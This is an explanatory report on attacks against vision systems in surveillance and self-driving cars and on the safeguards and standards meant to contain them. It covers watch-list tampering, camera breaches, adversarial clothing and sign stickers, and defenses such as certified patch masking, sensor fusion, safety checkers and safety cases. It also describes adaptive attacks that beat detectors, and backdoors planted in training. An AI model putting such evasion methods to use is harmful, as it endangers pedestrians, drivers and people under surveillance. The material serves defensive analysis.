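Someone who can edit a watch list can cause harm without fooling the model. If he deletes an entry, the system raises no alert when the wanted person walks past. If he adds an innocent woman's photo, the software correctly recognizes her, and an officer who compares the two pictures correctly agrees that they match. She could then be wrongly stopped, and a more accurate model would make that more likely.

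Whether she can clear herself depends on what the attacker changed. If he put her photo under a wanted man's name, her passport shows the error. If he added her own name and a false warrant, her passport seems to confirm the match, and an officer has to check the warrant with the court or police force that supposedly issued it.

There seems to be no public case of an outsider adding someone to a police face watch list. But outdated lists show what such an attack could lead to. In 2018, sheriff's deputies in California stopped Brian Hofer, a privacy campaigner, at gunpoint after a number-plate reader flagged his rental car. According to his lawsuit, police had already recovered the car after an earlier theft, but the database still listed it as stolen.

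### Stolen video and stolen logins

In March 2021, intruders broke into Verkada, a US company whose customers manage their security cameras through its cloud service. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, they gained access to about 150,000 live cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals and women's health clinics. Verkada wrote in its incident report that the intruders got in through a server its support staff used, and that they viewed video or images from fewer than 100 customers. The two accounts are compatible because the FTC counted the cameras the intruders could have watched, while Verkada counted the customers whose video or images they did view.

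The FTC also alleged that Verkada didn't know about the breach until the intruders told the press. The intruders wanted publicity, and a quieter group might have stayed longer. In 2024 Verkada agreed to set up a security program with outside assessments. It also agreed to pay $2.95 million, but for marketing emails that allegedly broke anti-spam law rather than for exposing the patients.

A surveillance camera that works correctly can still contribute to deaths if an attacker gains access to its feed. In a June 2025 audit, the US Justice Department's inspector general described a hacker who worked for the Sinaloa drug cartel in 2018. The hacker used an FBI official's phone data and Mexico City's camera system to follow the official and identify the people he met. The cartel used the information to intimidate potential sources and witnesses, and in some cases to kill them.

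Number-plate cameras carry a similar risk because a history of plate readings can reveal where a driver lives, works and worships. In January 2025, Wired reported that more than 150 Motorola plate readers had exposed live video and vehicle data on the open internet. Motorola blamed changes customers had made to their network settings.

In November 2025, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the FTC to investigate Flock Safety, which runs a large network of license plate readers in the United States. They cited stolen police passwords and objected that Flock didn't require a second login step, which would make a stolen password much less useful. Flock replied that 97% of its police customers had turned that step on. But many agencies share their cameras with others, so an intruder who got into one account at the remaining 3% could still search other agencies' cameras.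 The intruder would also be hard to spot, because the log would show the searches under a real officer's name.

In December 2025, 404 Media reported that at least 60 Flock video cameras that can zoom in on and follow people were open to anyone online without a password. Reporters watched themselves live on the exposed feeds. Flock called the problem a limited misconfiguration and said it had fixed it.

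### One break-in, many sites

Suppose 1,000 schools run separate camera systems, and each system has a 1% chance of a serious break-in every year. On average, attackers break into ten systems a year, and they have practically no chance of breaking into all 1,000 at once. If the schools share one platform with the same 1% risk, the long-run average is still ten schools a year, but most years have no break-ins, and about one year in 100 exposes all 1,000 schools.

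A shared platform can still be safer if its owner is much better at security than 1,000 school offices. The owner can also install a fix everywhere in a day, while separately managed cameras may stay vulnerable for years. But when the platform's defenses fail, a customer's own strong password can't make up for it. Verkada's customers had done nothing wrong, but intruders used a single support server to get into hospitals, schools and companies that had no other connection with each other.

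A single account can give access to tens of thousands of cameras. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that an officer at a Texas sheriff's office had run a search across more than 83,000 Flock cameras. The officer was an authorized user, but a thief with the same login could have run the same search.

Sharing a vision model also links sites, though more weakly. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes how developers reuse large pretrained vision models for many tasks, so products that look unrelated may have the same blind spots. Even different models can share a weakness. Zhou and colleagues designed their clothing using one detector, and in physical tests four other detectors also missed the wearer in 63% to 84% of frames.

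The wearer still has to walk past each camera, so he exploits the weakness in one place at a time. As with cars, though, a tampered model reaches every site that installs the update.

### Which attacks are the greater danger?

On present evidence, break-ins to surveillance systems are more likely and more harmful than the use of patterned clothing to fool them. Break-ins have happened repeatedly and often require no knowledge of computer vision. A single one can expose thousands of people who never learn of it. Patterned clothing helps only the wearer, who can't know in advance whether it will fool a particular camera system. It may also attract the attention of people nearby, though designs that look like ordinary clothes reduce that risk.

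Clothing designed to evade detection could become the greater concern at a site that relies on automatic alerts to keep people out, such as a warehouse with no night guard. An intruder there may need to walk past the camera undetected only once, and the best physical result so far suggests he might succeed about two times in five against a single camera running a detector similar to the one tested.

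The public record probably makes this comparison look more certain than it is. Intruders who steal video sometimes boast about it, and researchers can find exposed cameras, but a successful hiding attack produces no alert for anyone to investigate. Operators also have little duty to publish what they find. British data protection law, for example, requires organizations to report many personal data breaches to the regulator but not to the general public, and it doesn't count someone walking past a camera undetected as a breach.

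## Which technical safeguards stop an error before it becomes an action?

The most dependable safeguards check the vision model's output against information from another source, such as a lidar's distance measurement or a passport. Safeguards inside the model are improving, but even the strongest can guarantee its answer only against small patches on single images. Both kinds have drawbacks, usually false alarms, delay or lower accuracy on ordinary scenes.

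### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data. At each step, a program searches for the change to an image that most confuses the current model, then adjusts the model to label the altered image correctly. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖ρ‖ < η of L(M(I + ρ), ℓ) ].

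In the inner part, the attacker chooses the change ρ that makes the model's error L as large as possible, and in the outer part, training adjusts the model's settings θ to make that worst error small on average.

Their model correctly labelled 87.3% of ordinary images and 45.8% of attacked ones from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. By 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had raised accuracy on attacked images to about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. An attacker could therefore still fool a very well-trained model on about a quarter of the images, and labelling these images is a much easier task than driving.

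Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training, so a model hardened against faint changes to an image may still fail when someone sticks a patch on a sign. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) trained models on patches instead, including one for traffic signs. The models resisted patches much better and lost no accuracy on ordinary images. But this training takes several times as much computation as standard training, because it builds a new attack at every step.

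Adversarial training has at least held up against attackers who know about it, which most early defenses did not. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at a leading conference and broke six completely and one partly. The two whose claims held up both used adversarial training. Most of the broken defenses made it harder to calculate which changes would fool the model, but the researchers were able to approximate the calculation. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defenses, even though the designers had tried to test them against informed attackers.

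### What a patch certificate guarantees

A certified defense proves that, for a given image, no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer, whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is. The best-known method, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the image and checks whether the answer stays the same.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied a masking defense to photos of German road signs. They used 36 overlapping square masks, arranged so that any square patch covering up to 2.4% of the image fits under at least one of them. On a sign 75 cm wide, that is a sticker about 12 cm across. The model classifies the image under each mask and each pair of masks, 666 versions in all. If it labels every version correctly, the image is certified against square patches of up to 2.4%.

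If someone puts a patch on a certified sign, one of the masks hides the patch completely, and under that mask the altered sign looks exactly like the clean one. The model therefore gives the correct label whichever second mask the program adds. A wrong label can't stay the same under every second mask, because one of them will hide the patch and bring back the correct label. When the single-mask versions disagree, the program accepts a minority label only if it stays the same under every second mask, and otherwise keeps the majority label. For a certified sign, this always gives the correct answer.

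The share of images that qualify varies widely. The general results below use ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives the figures for PatchCleanser. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives those for PatchCURE, a faster successor. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for its own method.

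| Defense | Images | Patch size | Correct without an attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE | ImageNet | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| CertMask | ImageNet | 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| PatchCleanser, normal training | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, mask-aware training | Traffic signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

Traffic signs did so badly at first because a mask large enough to hide a patch can also hide the digits, and without them signs for 30, 50 and 80 km/h look the same. In a smaller model that Saxena and colleagues examined, none of 651 speed limit signs qualified. They then trained the models on signs with pairs of masks on them, particularly over the center, so the models learned to use whatever remained visible.

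The defense also causes more errors on unaltered signs. The larger model misread 0.8% of them with normal training and no masks, and 6.3% with the new training and the masks. Since most signs on the road carry no adversarial patch, a car could easily make more mistakes with this defense than without it.

In a test with digital patches, the model defended with masks read 85.7% of signs correctly, compared with 80.7% for the same model without them. The patches targeted the undefended model, so an attacker who knew about the masks might do better. The certified accuracy of 60.0% is more useful because even that attacker couldn't push accuracy on these 2,000 test images below it with a single patch of the permitted size.

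CertMask's higher figure should be treated with more caution. The program masks copies of each image so that k different masks cover any possible patch. If the labels for these masked versions disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly k times. But an attacker could design a patch that leaves the correct label on k + 1 versions. The program would then fall back on the majority label, which may be wrong. Lyu and colleagues prove that their masks cover every patch, but their theorems don't address this problem with the vote. They also present their method as the faster one, but by their own formula, the setting behind the 75.5% requires 1,176 masked versions of each image, more than the 666 in the traffic sign test.

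### Where the certificate ends

A patch certificate doesn't cover a sticker larger than the designers assumed, a poster over the whole sign, or light projected onto the sign. It covers two stickers some distance apart only if the designers planned for two. Zhou, Wei and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor a rival method could certify any image against two patches that each covered about 4.6% of it.

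Researchers certify clean test images, but the images a car receives may already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues prove that methods like PatchCleanser can't certify an image once the patch has changed the undefended model's answer. In their tests on attacked ImageNet photos with a 2% patch, PatchCURE recovered the correct label for 62.2% but could not certify any of them. A planner would have received mostly correct labels, with no indication of which were reliable.

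Their own method uses up to four masks at once. It certified 24.8% of the attacked photos and recovered the correct label for only 49.0%. Certifying the 50,000 photos in the standard ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per photo. A car at 50 km/h travels 34 m in that time.

Another approach needs less computation but only provides a warning. The program applies one mask at a time and raises an alarm if the model labels any masked version differently. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that one such detector successfully defended against more than 80% of actual patch attacks. But the alarm doesn't provide the sign's correct label, and many unaltered speed limit signs would trigger it if masking the digits changed the model's answer.

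All of these methods label a picture that another program has already cropped to a single object. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2023) protects the search for objects. It runs a detector on many partly covered versions of a scene and keeps objects even if they appear in only some of them, so a patch can't easily hide a pedestrian. It certified two to six times as many objects as earlier work, with about a 1% loss of ordinary performance. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that make false objects appear, and keeping detections from many versions of a scene creates more chances to keep a false one.

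### Checking whether views and frames agree

A printed pattern can change an object's label more easily than its movement. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a program that checks whether each object's label matches its track. If an object labeled "person" has a bounding box that moves and grows like a car's, the program raises an alarm. It caught 99% of attacks by people who knew about the program and wrongly flagged 5% of normal cases.

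If a car passes 200 objects an hour, a 5% rate means ten false alarms an hour. The car can't brake hard for each one, so it is better to use the alarm to reduce the camera's influence until another sensor confirms the object.

The check also needs a label and a track to compare. A successful hiding attack leaves neither, and Uber's software in Tempe discarded much of the relevant history every time the label changed. The camouflage that Ju and colleagues tested would probably pass the check, because it keeps the label "vehicle" and shifts the box steadily, as a real lane change would. Comparing cameras with overlapping views, as the AD² detector does, could reveal some of these shifts, but only if the pattern doesn't affect both cameras in the same way.

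Waiting for several frames to agree before acting filters out brief errors but delays the response. Five frames at 20 frames a second take a quarter of a second, about half the margin in the earlier example of a pedestrian 20 m ahead. Uber's one-second braking delay had a similar purpose, and it made the crash worse.

### Recognizing unfamiliar scenes

Another kind of check tests whether the input resembles the data the model learned from. Tsai and colleagues describe the usual design, in which a program learns what normal driving looks like, scores how far each new sample departs from it and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a set threshold. It can therefore catch attacks that nobody has seen before. But if what it learned about normal driving is inaccurate, it will miss attacks or raise many false alarms.

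*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) measured how well such scores separate two similar collections of small photos. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar photo, the best method ranked them correctly about 96% of the time, up from 85% for earlier methods. That is a large improvement, but far from enough for an alarm that runs continuously, because at 20 frames a second, even one false alarm in 1,000 frames would mean 72 an hour.

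Attackers who know about this kind of check have also beaten it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors they tested by searching for changes that fooled the model and the detector together. The checks are more reliable for fog, dirt and broken cameras, because these don't adapt to avoid detection.

### Two sensors are better only if they fail separately

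If two detectors each miss 1% of obstacles and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle 0.01% of the time. But if half of each detector's misses happen in thick smoke that blinds both, they miss the same obstacle about 0.5% of the time, 50 times as often. Adding the second detector then only halves the miss rate, even though each detector still misses 1% of obstacles.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that independent subsystems also make it affordable to test for very rare errors. Engineers need about a billion examples to show directly that a system makes a dangerous error only once in a billion cases. If the subsystems fail almost independently, about 100,000 examples for each one are enough. But engineers can't use the smaller test to confirm that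 the errors are independent, because joint failures would be too rare to appear in it.

Designers must also decide what the car does when sensors disagree. The table assumes that each sensor misses 1% of real obstacles and reports a false one in 0.1% of empty scenes, with independent errors:

| The car reacts if | Real obstacle missed | False obstacle accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor reports an obstacle | 1% | 0.1% |
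| Either of two sensors does | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Both of two sensors do | 1.99% | 0.0001% |
| At least two of three do | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

An attacker who knows how a car combines its two sensors can target whichever is easier to fool. If either sensor can trigger braking, the attacker can cause false braking by making one detect an object that isn't there. If both must agree, the attacker can prevent braking by hiding a real object from one. With a two-out-of-three vote, the attacker must deceive two sensors to cause either failure, which is the best argument for adding a third type of sensor.

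Systems that merge sensor data inside a neural network have no such clear rule. In *Fusion is Not Enough* (2024), Cheng, Choi and colleagues attacked only the camera in systems that combine camera and lidar, and cut the detection score of a target object from 0.728 to 0.156. The networks had evidently learned to rely on the camera even where the lidar data was good.

Few researchers have tested how well fusion resists attacks. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car perception. Only seven targeted fusion, and some of those interfered with just one sensor. Sixteen papers proposed a fusion-based defense, often without testing it against the attack in question. Only 15 of the 48 studies included real-world tests. The researchers conclude that attackers can exploit the fusion step itself, and that the field has wrongly assumed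 that redundancy brings security.

The first part of that conclusion is well supported, but their demonstration of the second part is weak. They pasted a pedestrian into a camera image and inserted matching points into the lidar data, and the detector reported a pedestrian with a score of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car. But they edited the data directly instead of deceiving any sensor. The detector they name, PointPillars, also normally uses only lidar, so the pasted image may have contributed nothing to the result.

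### A checker that can veto the planner

Some designs add a separate program that can reject the planner's decision. It should be much simpler than the planner so engineers can verify it thoroughly. Automatic emergency braking already provides this kind of check on human drivers. Cicchino (2017), of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that cars with forward collision warning and automatic braking had about 50% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash in Tempe, but Uber had switched it off.

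A checker needs a definition of danger. The Mobileye paper supplies one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping distance, changing lanes, giving way and driving where the view is blocked. For a car following another, the minimum distance is

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2B).

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car behind accelerates at rate a throughout its reaction time t and then brakes at only b, while the car in front brakes at up to B. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

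If both cars are doing 50 km/h, the reaction time is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 5 and 8 m/s², the minimum distance is about 17 m. If the car behind keeps that distance and the assumptions hold, it won't hit the car in front, however suddenly that car brakes. The values are a compromise, because allowing for harder braking by the car in front makes the rule safer but leaves a longer gap that other drivers will cut into.

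The proof assumes that the distance and both speeds are correct, so a checker that uses the same perception as the planner catches bad planning but not errors in perception. If the vehicle in front is stationary but perception reports that it is moving at 50 km/h, the checker still accepts a distance of 17 m, although the car needs 29 m. If the detector misses the vehicle altogether, the checker doesn't enforce any distance from it.

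One remedy is to have the checker detect obstacles independently. In *Perception Simplex* (2024), Bansal, Kim and colleagues use a conventional lidar program as the checker, running alongside the neural network. The program can't distinguish a pedestrian from a post, but its designers can state in advance which obstacles it will detect and at what distance. If it detects something in the car's path that the network has missed, the car brakes. The researchers tested the design in simulation. An attacker who can remove points from the lidar data could still make both the network and the checker miss an obstacle.

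Safety checks can also fail. In October 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a software update could trigger emergency braking unnecessarily. A communication fault between two of the car's chips had produced wrong speeds for other vehicles, and the emergency braking system responded correctly to that bad data.

### When the safe choice is to stop

A car needs a fallback after a veto or a sensor failure. Tsai and colleagues propose a verified backup module that takes over when a detector reports a fault in the main one. They tested their detection methods on a small model car with a blinded depth camera and altered perception software. The backup lets the car keep driving only if the fault is detected.

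When a self-driving car can't continue safely, the usual fallback is to stop, ideally out of the way of traffic. SAE calls the resulting state a "minimal risk condition", which is more accurate than "safe stop" because some risk remains. If a car stops in a motorway lane, a driver approaching at 110 km/h needs about 110 m to react and brake. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while trying to move out of traffic after a crash.

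A fallback that relies on remote staff can also fail when hundreds of cars need it at the same time. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city, and some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars had handled more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many had sent remote staff requests for confirmation, which created a backlog.

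Attackers can make a self-driving car stop, as protesters in San Francisco did with traffic cones. More cautious cars are generally easier to stop this way, and no level of caution eliminates both this risk and the risk of acting on a perception error.

A graded response reduces the conflict. Suppose a car doing 50 km/h detects a possible obstacle some way ahead and brakes gently, at 2 m/s², for one second while it collects more data. It slows to about 43 km/h, which shortens the distance it needs for a hard stop from 14 m to 10 m. If there turns out to be no obstacle, the driver behind has had to slow only slightly. This doesn't help when an obstacle first appears at close range, or when slowing down is the wrong response, as in deep water.

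### Checking a face

A surveillance alert usually reaches a person before anyone acts on it, so the main safeguards concern what that person receives and how they check it. Raising the similarity threshold for face matches removes the weaker lookalikes, but it also makes it easier to avoid a match by wearing glasses or make-up, because the disguise doesn't have to lower the score as much.

A second reviewer is most useful if they judge the pictures before learning what the software or the first reviewer concluded. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) measured the value of separate judgments on 20 difficult pairs of faces. Forensic examiners working alone had a median accuracy of 0.93, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's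 raised the median to 1.0. Combining two examiners helped less, presumably because two people are more likely to make the same mistake than a person and a program are.

Those examiners had months to finish the test, while an officer at a station may have seconds. A reviewer who sees only alerts also knows that the software found a match, so hiding the score doesn't make the review blind. Police could make it blind by mixing in pairs of photos known to show different people. This would also show how often each reviewer accepts a false match, but it would add work and delay to every genuine alert.

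Liveness checks are meant to detect when someone holds a photo, a screen or a mask in front of a camera that controls a door or an account. The software looks for signs of a real face, such as depth, skin texture or natural movement. In 2023 NIST published tests of 82 programs that do this from ordinary images. Some caught two or three types of fake, but none caught every type. Liveness checks don't prevent a false match to a passer-by, whose face is real, and they don't detect patterned clothing.

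### Protecting the camera and its video

Signed video lets investigators check whether anyone has altered a recording. The camera calculates a short digital fingerprint of each frame and signs the fingerprints with a secret key stored in a protected chip. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signatures. If someone changes even one pixel, the frame no longer matches its fingerprint. The frames are also numbered, so gaps in the numbers show that frames are missing.

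A signature shows which device recorded the video, but not that the scene in front of it was genuine. A camera will sign footage of an adversarial T-shirt or of a screen playing an old recording. People can also trick the camera's software. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates behind its image-signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken.

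Signing also doesn't keep video private. The intruders at Verkada watched genuine footage, so signing it would not have stopped them. Encrypting the video with a key that only the customer holds can prevent this kind of access, but then the supplier can't run its recognition software on the footage without that key.

Other protections make the device harder to take over. A hardened camera starts only software that its manufacturer has signed, has no shared default password, and accepts connections from only a few known computers. Tsai and colleagues add a check for cars that would also suit cameras. The device regularly calculates a fingerprint of its model files and settings and compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version. This catches a file changed on the device, but not a backdoor planted during training, because the approved version already contains the backdoor.

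## What must be shown before and after a self-driving system is released?

A company that follows the main standards has to show that its self-driving system can cope with broken parts, difficult scenes and hackers. Most large markets require similar evidence by law or are preparing to. In the United States, companies don't need federal approval of that evidence before putting the cars on the road. Attacks on perception get the least attention, because safety standards mostly exclude attacks and security standards mostly cover the car's electronics.

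### One missed pedestrian, several standards

Suppose a self-driving car fails to detect a pedestrian crossing a dark street. Which standard applies depends on why it missed her.

ISO 26262 covers harm from faulty electronics and software, such as a camera that freezes and keeps sending the same picture. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation comes up and whether anyone could still prevent the harm. Hitting a pedestrian can be fatal, driving in town at night is common, and a driverless car has nobody at the wheel, so this hazard would probably get ASIL D, the strictest of four ratings. The usual target at this level is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours of operation. The manufacturer also has to show that the car detects the frozen picture and responds in time.

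ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, such as when the camera works but the model doesn't recognize a woman in a dark coat. The Tempe crash, in which Uber's software kept relabelling a pedestrian, was largely a case of this. Under the standard, engineers look for conditions that trigger a wrong output, such as a dark coat combined with glare from oncoming headlights. They then improve the system or keep it off roads where those conditions occur. They also have to search for dangerous combinations that nobody has thought of, mainly through test drives and simulation. The standard sets no general pass mark, so the manufacturer decides how much remaining risk is acceptable and has to justify its choice.

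ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for the AI itself, including its training and test data. Overall accuracy can hide poor detection at night. A detector that finds 99.5% of pedestrians by day and 90% by night scores 99.0% overall if one in 20 test pictures is taken at night. Engineers therefore have to show that the data includes enough pedestrians at night and report the night results separately. They also have to check again after retraining, because a model that improves on average can get worse at night.

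The car might also miss the pedestrian because an intruder replaced its model file or cut off its camera. ISO/SAE 21434 covers such attacks. Under this standard, engineers list what an attacker could damage and how, then rate each attack by its likely harm and by the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it requires. UN Regulation 155 legally requires similar work in countries that apply it. An approval authority checks the company's security management, then the vehicle type. The EU has required this for all new cars since July 2024.

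UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument must cover all of these causes together. The standard lists topics, and the company must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It also requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests.

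Apart from Regulation 155, these documents are not laws in themselves. Companies follow them because customers, courts and approval authorities often expect it.

### Where a sticker on a sign falls

Suppose a sticker on a stop sign makes the car miss the sign. ISO 26262 offers little help, because every part works. The misreading looks like a typical ISO 21448 problem, and engineers who follow that standard would consider faded, dirty or vandalized signs. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so they could reasonably expect the security team to handle a pattern designed to fool the model.

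The security team protects the car's computers, networks and data, and the attacker has touched none of them. Encryption and passwords don't help when a working camera accurately records a misleading sign. ISO/SAE 21434 allows the team to treat the camera's view as a route for attack, and a thorough team would. But both teams could do their work properly and each assume the sticker was the other's job.

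A joint analysis starts with the harm, in this case a car that runs a stop line, and lists its accidental and deliberate causes together:

| | Dirty sign | Sticker designed to fool the model |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it? | Count how many signs are this dirty | Estimate the skill, time and access an attacker needs |
| How far does it spread? | Each dirty sign looks different | The attacker can copy a sticker that works |
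| What helps? | Better training data, a map of signs | A map of signs, reports from other cars |
| What counts as evidence? | Tests on a fair sample of signs | Tests by people trying to fool the car |

Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015) developed an early method of this kind in *SAHARA*. Engineers rate each threat by the resources and know-how it requires and by how serious the result would be. Any threat that could endanger people then also goes into the ordinary safety analysis. The ratings need regular updates because an effective sticker takes expertise to design but very little to copy once it has been published.

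Analyzing the causes together also shows where remedies conflict. A car that stops wherever its map shows a stop sign is harder to fool by hiding the sign. If it also ignores every stop sign missing from the map, it is harder to fool with a fake sign, but it will drive past a real temporary one at roadworks.

### A safety case for one claim

A small part of a safety case for the pedestrian might look like this, with invented test results:

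| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On dry town streets at night, at up to 50 km/h, the car detects a pedestrian in its path at least 21 m away |
| Argument | It needs 7 m to react and 14 m to brake, and its camera and lidar rarely both miss the same person |
| Evidence | In 30,000 varied night-time encounters, at least one sensor detected the pedestrian in time, and braking tests confirmed the 14 m |
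| Assumption | Future encounters will resemble the tested ones, and nobody has altered the scene or the sensors to cause a miss |

With no misses in 30,000 encounters, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. An attacker could make the last assumption false, for instance with an object that hides people from both sensors. The claim would then no longer hold, even though the test results would still be accurate.

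The company could state that the claim excludes attacks, but then another claim has to cover them, with evidence from people who tried to defeat both sensors. Excluding attacks in one document is dangerous if no other document covers them.

A safety case can also be detailed but wrong. A British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, about a year after its safety case was complete. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because people involved assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the exercise as paperwork. The usefulness of a safety case therefore depends on how hard someone looks for its errors.

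### Testing without waiting for accidents

Engineers can test how a car responds by adding errors to what it perceives, as in the earlier cruise control example. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) altered the scene information just before it reached the software that plans and controls the car's movement. Their simulated car crossed a junction without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across its path. They ran 8,695 normal simulations and 9,661 that each had one of six kinds of error.

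Missed objects, blind areas, false objects, errors in an object's angle, and delays all significantly increased the odds of a collision. The sixth kind of error, a linear shift in position, reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle but didn't significantly increase collisions. False objects may have led to crashes because a car that brakes in the middle of a junction for an object that isn't there stays in the way of real traffic.

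Injecting perception errors into a simulation lets testers analyse accidental failures and attacks together, because the planner receives the same wrong information whether fog or an attacker caused it. Some earlier methods could only distort or delete objects that existed in the simulation, so they couldn't test for phantom objects. But injecting an error doesn't show how often it would occur, and the result from one simulated junction may not hold on a motorway. An attacker could also cause the error at a worse moment than the one tested.

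Perturbation tests start earlier in the chain, by corrupting the sensor data. Lambertenghi and colleagues first applied 41 camera effects and 31 lidar effects to recordings. They then replayed recordings on the car's own computers to find out which effects ran fast enough, before trying any on the moving car. With its sensor data disturbed, the car, a Volkswagen, often behaved differently from what the recordings had suggested.

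Detailed physical models of weather were too slow for this, so the researchers used simpler ones. In their artificial fog, a lidar point at distance d survives with probability

P = e^(−αd),

where a larger α means thicker fog. If half the points survive at 50 m, about three quarters survive at 20 m and one quarter at 100 m. The software also adds false points near the car to imitate reflections from droplets. It can even restrict some effects to the points on a single road user, which would let engineers test the missed pedestrian directly. A car that passes has coped with an approximation of fog, so the safety case still needs some evidence from real fog.

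A third kind of test asks whether the model recognizes an object early enough for the car to act. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculated the distance a car needs to stop at a sign as

stopping distance = sr/3.6 + s²/(250f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the grip between tires and road. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction, the result is 25.84 m on dry asphalt and 50.72 m on wet. The wet figure uses a very low grip of 0.25. With 0.5, which is more typical of good tires on a wet road, it would be about 32 m.

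The researchers, who are or were at NIST, ran several public detectors on mostly simulated scenes. They required the detectors' average confidence in the stop sign to exceed a threshold while the car still had room to stop. Fog and low sun reduced performance most, and greater distance reduced it further. Bad weather can lengthen the stopping distance and shorten the detection distance at the same time, so testing the two separately would miss the most dangerous combination.

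They also used disagreement between the detectors as a sign of unreliable perception. This is sensible for fog, but the detectors were all trained on the same dataset, so they could all give the same wrong answer. A good result would support only the detection step of a safety case.

### How many miles are enough?

Counting crashes over a long distance seems a simpler way to show that a car is safe. If crashes of some kind occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−λn). Setting this chance to 5% gives

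λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n miles without such a crash, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. In the United States, about 1.2 people die on the roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show that its cars do no worse, a company needs about 3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death.

A system that is only as safe as human drivers would almost certainly fail this test:

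| True death rate | Deaths expected in 250 million miles | Chance of passing with none |
|---|---|---|
| Same as humans | 3 | 5% |
| Half as high | 1.5 | 22% |
| A tenth as high | 0.3 | 74% |

One death during testing raises the required distance to about 395 million miles, and two raise it to about 525 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8 billion miles at human drivers' rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND did similar calculations with a slightly lower death rate. They found that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance required if no deaths occur.

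No company can do that before every release. Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, so a large fleet can reach such totals, but only once the cars are carrying passengers. Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner, since 2.5 million miles are enough for an event 100 times as common as a death. But fewer minor crashes don't necessarily mean fewer deaths.

The human benchmark is also imperfect because it includes drunk drivers, old cars and rural roads. Strictly, the count starts again whenever a software change affects driving, as the update behind Waymo's school-bus violations did.

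For attacks, the calculation breaks down, because mileage measures risk in the scenes that cars happened to meet. If a share a of approaches to stop signs involves an altered sign, the overall rate of violations is

R = (1 − a)r₀ + ar₁,

where r₀ is the rate at ordinary signs and r₁ the rate at altered ones. Suppose a car misses one ordinary sign in a million but an altered sign fools it 37% of the time, as in the earlier example. If only one approach in 100,000 involves an altered sign, those signs cause 3.7 times as many violations as all the ordinary ones. A company that has never met an altered sign knows nothing about r₁, however far its cars have driven.

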